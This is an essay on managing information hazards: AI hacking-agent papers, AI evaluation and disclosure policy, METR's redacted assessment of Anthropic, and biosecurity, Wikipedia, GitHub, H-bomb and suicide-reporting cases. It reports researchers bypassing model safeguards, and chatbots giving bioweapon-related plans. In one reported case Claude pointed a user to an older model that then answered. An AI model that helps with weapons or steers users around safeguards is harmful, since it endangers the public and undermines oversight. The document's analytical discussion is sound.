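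Thirty-one of the papers discussed dual use, and eight took a concrete step against misuse. Twenty-seven released material that an attacker could use directly. Of these, 21 published the agent's code, and six published the prompts that direct its attacks but not all of the code.

Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it had an ethics section and whether it discussed both good and bad consequences. On most points they recorded whether the paper covered the matter fully, partly or not at all. A paper counted as discussing dual use if it mentioned the possibility of abuse, even without an example. To count as taking a concrete countermeasure, its authors had to do at least one of these things:

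- report a newly discovered software flaw to the vendor
- tell an AI company how they had got past its model's safeguards
- refuse to release the agent, or restrict access to it, explicitly for security reasons
- give defenders advice specific to attacks by AI

These definitions set a lower bar for awareness than for action, which widens the gap between them. General advice to defenders, such as limiting what outsiders can reach on a network, did not count as a concrete countermeasure. If it had, about a third of the papers would have qualified, instead of about one in seven. Such advice may be useful, since most of the agents used well-known attacks. Only one paper reported a new software flaw, so the others had nothing to report to a vendor.

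Another 23 papers did not say whether the agent was available. Even if we assume their authors all withheld it for safety, and count general advice as protection, 16 of the 54 papers still offered the public no protection.

Authors who released their agents were more likely to mention the danger than those who did not:

| | Released code or prompts (27 papers) | Did not (27 papers) |
|---|---|---|
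| Discussed dual use | 19 | 12 |
| Took a concrete countermeasure | 4 | 4 |
| Took a concrete countermeasure or gave general advice | 11 | 7 |

Perhaps authors feel they should mention misuse when they publish a tool. But acknowledging the danger does not make the tool safer, and readers cannot take it as a sign that the authors withheld anything.

In a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, an agent exploited most of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions. The study is one of the few papers to restrict access for security reasons, and the researchers also told the AI company what its model could do. Many other teams still built similar agents.

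The study has several limits. Happe and Cito could see only what the papers reported, so they would have missed any private warnings. Happe did the first round of scoring and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then scored the papers as a check, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements. At least five of the 54 papers are their own, including one of the two they used to search for others. They did not look for attacks that used the released agents, so the study measures how researchers behave, not how much harm they cause.

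Of the 54 papers, 49 described precautions such as running the agent on a sealed network. These precautions protect the experiment, but anyone who downloads the agent can leave them out.

Security conferences have begun to set stricter ethics rules. In 2026, all six conferences that Happe and Cito examined reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, and two required a separate ethics section. Only 20 of the 54 papers had such a section, though most were written before these rules. USENIX Security now requires authors to say how they have reduced the harms or to list the ones they have not addressed. Happe and Cito suspect that authors will satisfy most such rules by writing about harm without preventing it. They would rather ask authors directly about releasing code and helping defenders.

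### Which flaws to report privately first

In nine of the 54 papers, researchers bypassed an AI model's safeguards, but none of the nine mentions telling the model's developer. That omission would be striking in ordinary software security. Happe and Cito think researchers now see such bypasses as routine, and they call for a common practice of reporting them.

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, to meet AEF-1. This standard from the AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and it requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

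Transluce treats a problem as a security vulnerability if nearly everyone agrees that it is bad, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and the developer has a specific and feasible way to fix it. Ordinary software flaws usually qualify, and so do the most serious weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as a single method that defeats them on almost any subject. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, though it may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a real effort. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

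Most other problems count as behavioural flaws, and Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any warning. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users so much that it agrees when they want to stop taking their medicine. Perhaps nobody knows how to fix this within 60 days. Criminals would gain little from reading about it, while patients and their families could switch to a safer product. Transluce would therefore have good reason to publish at once.

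As with software flaws, delaying publication is useful when somebody can use the time to protect people. The hardest cases are dangerous weaknesses that nobody can fix, such as those in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. These weaknesses do not meet Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability, and Transluce can withhold the details as an information hazard, with no deadline for publishing them.

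Transluce may withhold some of its test prompts. If it published them all, a developer could block those exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Transluce can use the private prompts to check whether a fix works. It may also give no advance notice to developers that retaliate against researchers or do not promise them safe harbour, which gives companies a reason to treat researchers well.

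Contracts override all of these rules. Transluce sometimes gets special access to a company's systems, and the company may require a non-disclosure agreement in return. Such an agreement may leave the evaluators who know most about a company with less freedom than others to write about it.

### How much an outside assessment can tell the public

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers how to arrange this kind of access. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work this way. The paper assumes that evaluators will tell the company everything they find, and describes four options for telling the public.

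Suppose an evaluator spends May inside a company and concludes that its staff take too long to review serious incidents. The public might then read one of the following:

| Option | What the public would learn |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that the evaluator was there |
| A statement | The evaluator visited in May to study how the company handles incidents |
| A summary | Reviews take too long, and the company should hire more reviewers. The evaluator could not see records from before March |
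| A detailed report | The same, with the evidence: the evaluator examined 40 incidents, staff took 12 days on average to review them, and three cases remain unexplained |

Companies would find it easiest to agree to the first two options. But a bare statement could mislead people who assume a company must be safe because somebody inspected it. A summary gives the conclusion but leaves readers to trust the evaluator's judgement. The evaluator and the company may also disagree about what the summary should include. For example, a company might want to leave out an incident that nearly caused harm, on the ground that no harm occurred.

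Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. These take longer to prepare and are more likely to expose a weakness that somebody could exploit, so the company should be able to redact sensitive information. The evaluator should control the rest of the text and tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions. The company should then say publicly which recommendations it will follow and why it rejects any others.

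A company might also want an exit clause, which would let it block the findings and leave only a statement that the assessment took place. This might persuade a reluctant company to let evaluators in, but it would also let the company stop publication in the cases the public most needs to hear about. Charnock and colleagues' final recommendations would not allow such a clause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limits on redaction. A company could remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to somebody else, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The commercial exception is broad, because an AI company could describe much of its research as commercially sensitive. The company may therefore still be able to remove most of the evidence for an unfavourable finding, even if it has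 to publish the finding itself.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and report their evidence and conclusions to the public.

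The first major test came on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had used internal data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI in research caused most of the acceleration.

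METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let METR tell readers that the redactions were important, and METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

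Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern differs from those behind most of the Forum's tiers. A criminal could probably do little with a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research, but a rival company could copy the methods. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in preventing that. It also has a safety argument, since Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, and faster rivals would make that harder. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed, because both lead to the same redactions.

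The redactions still left some criticism of Anthropic public. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk, and Anthropic let it publish that disagreement.

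#### Why earlier reviews lost less

METR's earlier work with Anthropic had mostly been checking the company's own reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March after seeing an unredacted copy, and discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Readers could not see the missing parts, but METR, an outside organization, had compared the two versions.

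A report without redactions can also omit evidence it relies on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, but the report under review relied substantially on tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had summarised and not published. METR did not judge whether the company was right to leave them out.

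Other assessments were published almost in full. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that none of them had removed anything important to its conclusions beyond what the text noted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under much stricter terms, which let Anthropic redact any part of the review or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

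Anthropic formally had more power over that October review than over the November assessment, yet only the November assessment had to leave out most of its best evidence. The difference in access probably explains this. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team saw extensive data about how the company does research. Deeper access lets evaluators reach better conclusions, but it also gives them more evidence they cannot share.

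#### Can anyone check the conclusions?

The missing evidence matters more because much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, and other experts might have interpreted it differently. Investors can rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing every invoice, partly because auditors follow established rules. Nobody has agreed on such rules for measuring how fast AI is improving itself.

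Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, makes a broader version of this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers cannot develop one if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they cannot see. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* likewise reports no consensus on good practice in modelling these risks.

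Cotra's argument is strong for evidence about methods, such as how an evaluator measures the speed of research. It is weaker for the details of Anthropic's research techniques, because other scientists may be able to improve the measurements without them. Readers cannot tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind. Some of that material will go out of date, so Anthropic could promise to publish it after a year or two, when rivals would have less to gain. If Anthropic published a hash of the unredacted text now, as it does for software flaws, readers could later confirm that nobody had altered the text.

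On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full text. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, described the material as highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White called this a trade-off that the company would keep assessing.

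Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial information, but saw no reason to withhold it from a committee that would not publish it. Byrne also thought the refusal strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's stated reason does not fully answer this request, because a committee does not build AI models. The company might still fear a leak, which each additional reader makes more likely. The committee would also need expert help to interpret data that METR itself found ambiguous. But a second group of experts could at least check whether they would draw the same conclusions, which nobody can do from the published version.

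## What rules do forums, websites and news outlets follow?

METR's evaluators had a written agreement about what they could publish. Students in reading groups, Wikipedia editors and newspaper reporters rarely have one, and often have no vendor to warn. They rely on their own judgement and the rules of their group, site or newspaper.

### What a reading group can discuss

In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) advise beginners taking a pandemics course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. They ask groups not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm with biology, even to find weaknesses in defences. Most people who work on pandemics do not focus on the most extreme cases, so Bakerlee and Alexanian worry that well-meaning discussion groups could do most of the world's brainstorming about those cases.

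Groups can instead discuss well-documented history, such as smallpox or the Soviet weapons programme, and defences that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air. If they need an imaginary threat, they can give it alarming properties without explaining how it would work. The guidance pairs several safe topics with details to avoid:

| Safe to discuss | Leave out |
|---|---|
| An imaginary virus that spreads like measles and kills 99 per cent of the people it infects | The biology behind those properties |
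| The fact that some DNA suppliers do not screen their orders properly | A list of those suppliers |
| How much AI models can explain about well-known biological weapons | What they can do to invent new ones |

The general fact is enough for most of a reading group's arguments. For example, students can debate whether the law should require DNA suppliers to screen orders without knowing which suppliers don't, although a regulator would need to know.

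Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start new projects, gives similar advice in a summary of writing on the subject. It published the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can. A writer can often make an example more abstract without weakening the argument.

Bakerlee and Alexanian try to estimate how much risk is added by publicising a threat too soon. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years and will become widely known in 10 years anyway. Publicising it today would lengthen the world's exposure from 20 years to 30, which increases the risk from that design by half. They say this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

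That figure is a mistake, because 5 per cent was the design's share of the risk, not its probability. The total risk would rise by 2.5 per cent in relative terms, from, say, a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent. That increase is still large when millions of lives are at stake, though very few conversations would reveal anything so dangerous.

Nonlinear's summary includes a two-step test for deciding when to worry. The first step is to consider how much the information could affect, and the second is to consider how many other people know it or soon will. Suppose a retired engineer realises that the same cheap part holds most of a country's flood gates shut. This could affect whole towns, so the engineer should go on to the second step. If every maintenance worker already knows, secrecy would achieve little, and the engineer should press for guards and stronger parts. If hardly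 anyone knows, it makes sense to control the information itself.

The second step is easy to get wrong because specialists tend to assume that other people know what they know. Even when anyone could look up a fact, few people may have thought about it.

### Asking someone first

Both guides recommend consulting others before publishing, which guards against the unilateralist's curse. Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest checking with a more senior person in the field before writing a blog post or organising a hackathon. The first message should mention only that there is a concern, since email and web forms are poor places for the details.

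They offer an anonymous form for this and mention that Alexanian does not award grants in the field. That may matter to a beginner who hopes for funding and does not want to look reckless or foolish. A beginner who is too frightened to ask anyone might publish something dangerous, whereas a false alarm takes little of an adviser's time.

In *Bioinfohazards*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that privately telling one key researcher about an idea may bring almost all the benefits of sharing it and avoid most of the risks. They also warn about passing details to somebody whose job is to spread information. In their invented example, a researcher finds a way to make a disease pass from guinea pigs to people and tells a journalist, so that pet owners will be careful. The journalist publishes the method to give the researcher credit.

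People can do harm through carelessness as well as malice. In 1997 a lethal rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the government had refused to approve it for pest control. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it. The farmers presumably knew about the refusal and ignored it, so a rule requiring people to ask first would not have stopped them.

The advice also gives a few senior people a lot of influence. They may share the same blind spots, and a beginner can't easily tell whether their caution is reasonable. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect some experienced colleagues to disagree with parts of their guidance.

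They are wary even of small, trusted groups that want to discuss specific attacks in private, because vetting people is hard. They cite Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow despite having passed security checks. But they accept that somebody may need to tell a few people about a specific threat so those people can develop a defence.

### Stopping a conversation without advertising it

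Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend that groups agree at the start that anyone may interrupt and say so when a discussion becomes too specific. A participant can also suggest a historical example in place of the one under discussion. If objecting would make everyone more curious, it may be better to change the subject and talk to the speaker afterwards, or do nothing.

Someone who thinks a post on a public forum is dangerous can send a private message to the author or a moderator. A public reply calling the post dangerous draws attention to the dangerous part and may keep the post near the top of the page. According to Nonlinear's summary, people often resent censorship, find it interesting in itself, and take it as a sign that the information is worth having.

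Examples show that a public objection can backfire, but it is uncertain how often this happens. Nonlinear's summary cites a writer who noticed that articles on the subject keep repeating the same ten or so cases. Successful suppression goes unreported, so nobody can count the attempts that worked.

Crawford and colleagues complain that people in their community shout "Info hazard!" to end conversations about biology, sometimes when the information is already available. The objector may refuse to explain why because the reasons could be hazardous too, so the others don't learn which information is considered too dangerous to discuss.

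Open conversation can also prevent accidents. In the early 1970s a graduate student mentioned that her laboratory, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, might use a virus to move bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Because she mentioned it, a scientist named Pollack learned of the plan and reminded Berg that the virus caused tumours in small animals. The laboratory had not fully considered this danger.

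### When nobody can fix the weakness

In *Random Developer's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user Random Developer (2025) argues that people should sometimes say nothing. Coordinated disclosure has mostly worked well in computer security, but Random Developer thinks it depends critically on flaws being fixable. Many weaknesses in the physical world cannot be fixed, or are very expensive to reduce, even though specialists know about them and somebody may have described them in an obscure document.

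This is a good objection to applying a 90-day deadline to everything, but it has limits. "Unfixable" often means that a fix would cost more than the people responsible want to pay. They are also the most likely to call a weakness unfixable, and they may change their minds only when voters or customers find out. People at risk can sometimes protect themselves without a fix, as when pharmacies could move medicines behind the counter before anyone had designed a better cap.

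There are also options between silence and full publication. Google's quantum team could warn bitcoin owners without publishing its circuits, even though nobody can move some of the vulnerable coins. Random Developer's argument is strongest when applied to the method, and to weaknesses so obscure that mentioning them would help an attacker.

### Wikipedia and GitHub

People who run large websites can't consult a senior colleague about every page, so they need rules that thousands of strangers can apply. Under Wikipedia's "not censored" policy, editors do not remove accurate, relevant material just because somebody finds it offensive, though they must follow US law.

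Two other Wikipedia rules restrict dangerous detail indirectly. Editors cannot publish original research, so a new attack should not appear there first. Articles also should not be instruction manuals. An article about an explosive can give its history and basic chemistry, but an editor can delete a recipe without arguing that it is dangerous. Neither rule prevents an editor from compiling facts scattered across obscure publications, which may be the help an attacker needs most.

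In 2013 France's domestic intelligence agency asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, to remove an article about a military radio station. Much of the article's content had come from a television report made with the air force's help. The foundation refused because the agency would not say which part was secret. The agency then summoned a French volunteer and threatened him with prosecution until he deleted the article. Another editor restored it from Switzerland, and it became the most-read page on French Wikipedia that weekend.

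Quieter requests have sometimes succeeded. After the Taliban kidnapped the *New York Times* reporter David Rohde in November 2008, the newspaper asked other news organisations not to report it because it feared publicity would put him in more danger. Wikipedia administrators repeatedly removed news of the kidnapping until he escaped in June 2009. Wikipedia's sourcing rule gave them a reason, because hardly any reliable outlet had reported it. Unlike most requests for secrecy, this one was meant to protect a specific person for a limited time.

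In March 2021, criminals and spies were breaking into Microsoft's Exchange email servers. About a week after Microsoft released patches, a researcher posted proof-of-concept code for the attack to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where programmers share code. GitHub removed it within hours.

Some security researchers accused GitHub of removing the exploit to protect its owner. They regularly studied and published exploits for flaws that already had patches, and doubted that GitHub would have treated another company's product the same way. Others supported the removal because tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched. GitHub had no clear rule for weighing the availability of a patch against the number of servers still at risk.

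GitHub published draft rules on exploits and malicious software in April 2021, asked for comments, and adopted a revised version that June. The rules allow people to post such code for research. They forbid using GitHub to carry out an attack, for example by hosting a program that infected computers download. If attackers widely abuse research code in this way, GitHub may restrict access to it. It would normally start by requiring visitors to log in, remove the code only as a last resort, and lift the restriction when it can. Whoever posted the code can appeal.

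GitHub's rule depends mainly on how people are using the code, while Bakerlee and Alexanian's depends on what a listener might learn. GitHub's rule suits its users, many of whom need exploits to test their own systems and can install a patch. It would be a bad rule for biology, because restricting a file after someone noticed misuse would be too late. Even for software, removing a file from one site does little once people have copied it elsewhere.

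### The hydrogen bomb article

News organisations usually decide for themselves whether to publish dangerous technical information. In 1979, however, the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist who wrote it, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and visits to factories. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

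In *United States v. The Progressive*, the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, no matter who works it out. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily banned publication. He reasoned that the magazine could recover from a mistaken ban, but that mistakenly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war.

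The ban lasted about six months. The lawsuit made others curious, and some began looking for the secret. One was Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, who set out similar information in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether it could have kept the ban. The lawsuit failed badly at protecting the secret, because it revealed that the government thought an amateur's account was accurate enough to suppress. Nobody has shown that the article helped a country build a hydrogen bomb, but that is weak evidence in favour of publishing it, since countries that want one face much larger obstacles than getting an outline of the design. The Nth Country Experiment had suggested the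 same about simpler bombs.

### What The New York Times printed about chatbots

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* appeared in April 2026. Experts had given the newspaper more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed how to obtain, make or spread dangerous biological material. The article named the chatbots in most of its examples and described the conversations in general terms, with a few short quotations. The newspaper and its sources kept back several things:

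| Who withheld it | What they withheld | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper, at the request of the microbiologist David Relman | The pathogen in a plan that a chatbot gave Relman, and other specifics | Fear of inspiring an attack |
| Relman | The name of that chatbot | A confidentiality agreement with its maker |
| The genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt | Some conversations | He thought them too dangerous to share |
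| A scientist in the Midwest | The scientist's own name | Fear of professional reprisals |

Relman tested the chatbot before its release and thought the safeguards its maker then added were insufficient. The confidentiality agreement protected the company rather than the public, because it kept readers from finding out which product he meant.

The article was less cautious about some other details. It named a way to spread material over a city but left out the instructions. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read the conversations for the newspaper, said this kind of logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. In Bostrom's terms, the newspaper withheld the data hazard but printed part of the idea hazard. It also reported that Claude had refused to discuss a crop disease, which the article did not name, but had suggested switching to an older version, which answered. Readers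 could learn from this that an older model might answer more.

Esvelt and other scientists worried that such coverage could guide attackers, but hoped it would make companies improve their products. Esvelt argued that companies cannot fix a problem if no expert warns them. That is a reason to tell the companies, two of which Esvelt had consulted for. The case for also telling the public is that companies may respond faster under pressure and voters can ask for rules.

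The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished plausible text from "what they'd need to act" and said Anthropic deliberately sent users to older models because those were less likely to provide harmful information. Google said its experts had found several of the answers harmless and publicly available. It also said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including a request for instructions for making a virus. That change suggests Google did not think every answer was harmless, though it may simply be cautious.

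Sceptics told the newspaper that chatbots repeat what is already online and that making a virus takes years of practice. The virologist Gustavo Palacios compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He worried more about experienced people using AI, which fits the evidence that missing information matters most to someone who already has the skills.

Readers could not settle the disagreement because they could not see the conversations. The scientist in the Midwest said that the 8,000 words of virus instructions contained errors but could still have helped a malicious person significantly. Only an expert with the full text could judge that claim. The newspaper partly addressed this problem by showing the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. This is a form of tiered access, although the newspaper chose both the experts and the comments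 it printed. It also disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright.

### What suicide reporting can teach

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure how many a newspaper article causes or prevents. Researchers have much better evidence about news coverage of suicide, which many people read and which may lead some vulnerable readers to imitate the suicides it describes.

The World Health Organization first published advice for journalists on reporting suicide in 2000 and has updated it several times. It asks journalists who cover suicide not to describe the method or identify the location, and to avoid sensational headlines, prominent or repeated stories, and simple explanations for a death. It recommends stories about people who coped with a crisis, and information about where to get help. In the United States, people can call or text 988, and in Britain and Ireland they can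 call Samaritans on 116 123.

In 2020 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues published a meta-analysis in the *BMJ*, combining studies that compared the number of suicides before and after media reports. They found 31 studies and used the 20 with a moderate risk of bias in their main analysis:

| What the media reported | Change in deaths afterwards | 95 per cent confidence interval | Studies |
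|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides rose by 13 per cent | 8 to 18 per cent | 14 |
| A celebrity's suicide, including the method | Suicides by the same method rose by 30 per cent | 18 to 44 per cent | 11 |
| Suicide in general | 0.2 per cent more for each additional article | 0.3 per cent fewer to 0.8 per cent more | 5 |

If 1,000 suicides would normally have occurred in the weeks after a celebrity's death, a 13 per cent rise means 130 more. The studies of celebrities typically tracked deaths for 28 days. The studies of general reporting typically tracked them for only one day, so they could easily have missed a delayed effect.

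These studies were observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. A celebrity's death can also affect people who hear of it from friends or on social media. The 30 per cent figure does not isolate the effect of printing the method, because the studies compared periods before and after the news, not similar stories with and without that detail. But one would expect a larger rise in deaths by the same method if some people were imitating what they had read.

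Vienna provides more direct evidence about guidelines. In 1987, after dramatic coverage of one kind of suicide, Austrian experts asked journalists to report such deaths differently. The newspapers largely complied, and suicides of that kind fell sharply within months and stayed low. The timing supports the advice, although the evidence comes from one city with no randomly chosen comparison group.

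The evidence from suicide studies applies best to attacks that people can copy without special skill. A small effect on each of several million readers can cause many deaths if any of them could act on what they read. Very few readers could build a virus from a newspaper article, and those who could are probably not acting on a sudden impulse. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how much a technical detail would help a trained biologist, or whether a published exploit leads to more attacks than patches prevent.

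Product tampering is a closer match. In 1982 somebody put poison in Tylenol painkiller capsules in the Chicago area and killed seven people. According to Nonlinear's summary, such poisonings had been possible for a long time but started happening in clusters once the news spread. Newspapers could not have kept the danger secret, because people had to know to throw away the capsules. The suicide guidance suggests telling customers exactly what to avoid and leaving out only how the poisoner did it.

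## What does withholding cost, and who should decide?

A newspaper that leaves out how a poisoner opened the capsules does its readers almost no harm, since they only need to know which bottles to throw away. Other omissions do serious harm, and the people harmed often don't know that anything is missing.

### How withholding does harm

Mistakes last longer when few people can check the evidence, as with the botulinum toxin that seemed untreatable until other laboratories tested it. A whole field's mistakes about its risks can go uncorrected for the same reason. In *Anonymous answers*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, 11 biosecurity specialists give their views on managing information hazards. One of them, Expert 7, suspects that colleagues' accounts of the worst threats contain severe mistakes, but can't see enough of their reasoning to find them. Expert 7 thinks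 these colleagues don't deserve so much trust, because they make too many errors on subjects that Expert 7 can judge.

Secrecy can also keep information from the people whose job is to stop an attack. According to Expert 5, the DNA suppliers that screen orders are told about only some of the sequences the government considers dangerous, because it treats the rest as an information hazard. A supplier might therefore fill an order that an official would have recognised as a threat.

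Policymakers are hard to persuade when advocates can't explain their reasons. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a researcher named Nadia, gives the example of stockpiling powered respirators, which supply the wearer with filtered air. At $500 each, buying enough for 1 per cent of the world's population would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year before storage. An official would want to know what disease makes ordinary masks inadequate, but the advocates are reluctant to describe it.

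A commenter replied that advocates can justify most such policies by pointing to natural pandemics or laboratory accidents. This is good advice when those risks alone justify the spending. When they don't, advocates are giving officials a reason that the advocates themselves don't find decisive, and officials who notice may stop trusting them. One of Nadia's mentors said such advocacy was already causing a backlash.

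Newcomers lose the chance to learn by watching experienced people argue. One researcher quoted in the post complains that junior colleagues fixate on a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light. Expert 3 has met researchers who worried that others might misuse their work but didn't know that anyone studied the problem.

Some newcomers may also encounter the hazard by accident. Crawford and colleagues imagine a scientist who learns that a bacterium often escapes from apparently sealed laboratories but doesn't publish the finding, so researchers elsewhere study the bacterium with weak precautions. In another of their examples, people who find a discussion group's rules too strict leave and start a group with much looser ones.

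People who hold secrets can gain more influence than their evidence justifies, because outsiders have to either defer to them or ignore them. Expert 7 says a few people in biosecurity have gained a great deal of power this way. Nadia makes a related complaint that staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, acted as gatekeepers for newcomers but had little time to explain their judgements. Open Philanthropy was funding Nadia's research, so the complaint carried some personal risk.

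Finally, a claim of danger can hide other reasons for withholding information. In a comment on the post, the head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, which advises donors, listed obstacles to openness unrelated to hazards, including the time it takes to publish, relations with possible donors, and public relations. Expert 8 says people usually avoid accusing a country of having a biological weapons programme because they want to work with that country later. These can be good reasons for discretion, but outsiders can't weigh them if they hear only that the information is dangerous. Anthropic did disclose its commercial reason when it redacted METR's evidence.

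Most of these claims rest on personal experience. Better evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Gross, in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that the affected companies moved their patenting into other fields, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. The orders also delayed commercial use and held back later inventions. Gross reports that patents kept secret for a long time received fewer citations.

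The orders do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, so the country gained some security in return. A researcher who leaves one method out of a paper imposes a much milder restriction and probably does less harm.

### What the 11 specialists disagree about

Roughly four of the specialists whom 80,000 Hours interviewed want more openness, four stress caution, and three mainly choose what to say according to the audience or purpose. 80,000 Hours picked people it trusted, so the even split is weak evidence of opinion across the field, and the specialists' reasons are more informative.

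On the side of openness, Expert 9 argues that fixing many weaknesses takes money or new laws, which governments can't provide if nobody tells them about the problem. Expert 5 thinks frank discussion could deter attackers, because an honest account would describe years of expensive failure and a good chance of arrest, unlike the exciting stories about a weapon built in a garage that kills a billion people. Expert 3 wants people from more disciplines to look for solutions. Expert 7 thinks excessive care now causes more trouble than carelessness, but still keeps other people's secrets to be trustworthy.

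Among the cautious experts, Expert 11 worries most about attention hazards, and recalls that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Expert 1 would discuss threats in general but not publicise the genetic sequences of new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, because DNA has become much easier to make. Expert 8 is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it. Expert 10 asks whether sharing a fact is necessary to get something done, and whether the listener has the power to do it and can be discreet.

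Expert 6 would give security officials a detailed account and biosecurity colleagues a more general one, and might not mention deliberate misuse to the public. Expert 2, who works in government, can pass a warning to people able to act on it and wants academics to have a safe way to do the same. Expert 4 first considers the purpose of sharing, and admits to having no good numbers on how hard malicious people would try.

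None of the 11 sources argues for publishing step-by-step instructions. They disagree about discussing threats, and much of that disagreement is about how many dangerous people the discussion would attract, which nobody has measured.

Jeff Kaufman wants shorter embargoes for software flaws but defends more secrecy in biology. In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023), Kaufman accepts that people could work faster if they could all discuss their worst fears, but calls biology's level of caution "about right" because the field has no vendor to notify. The lack of a vendor is a good reason to withhold methods. It is a weaker reason to conceal that a threat exists, because without a vendor to issue a patch, advocates have to persuade many more people to pay for a defence.

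### Why the most optimistic team decides

People who weigh all this carefully will still sometimes be wrong, and a mistake becomes more likely when several of them can each act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model this problem mathematically in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose five teams discover the same method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each team wants what is best for everyone but has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41 per cent. With ten teams, it rises to about 65 per cent.

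Even if no team is selfish or biased, the group's behaviour depends on its highest estimate rather than its average one. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

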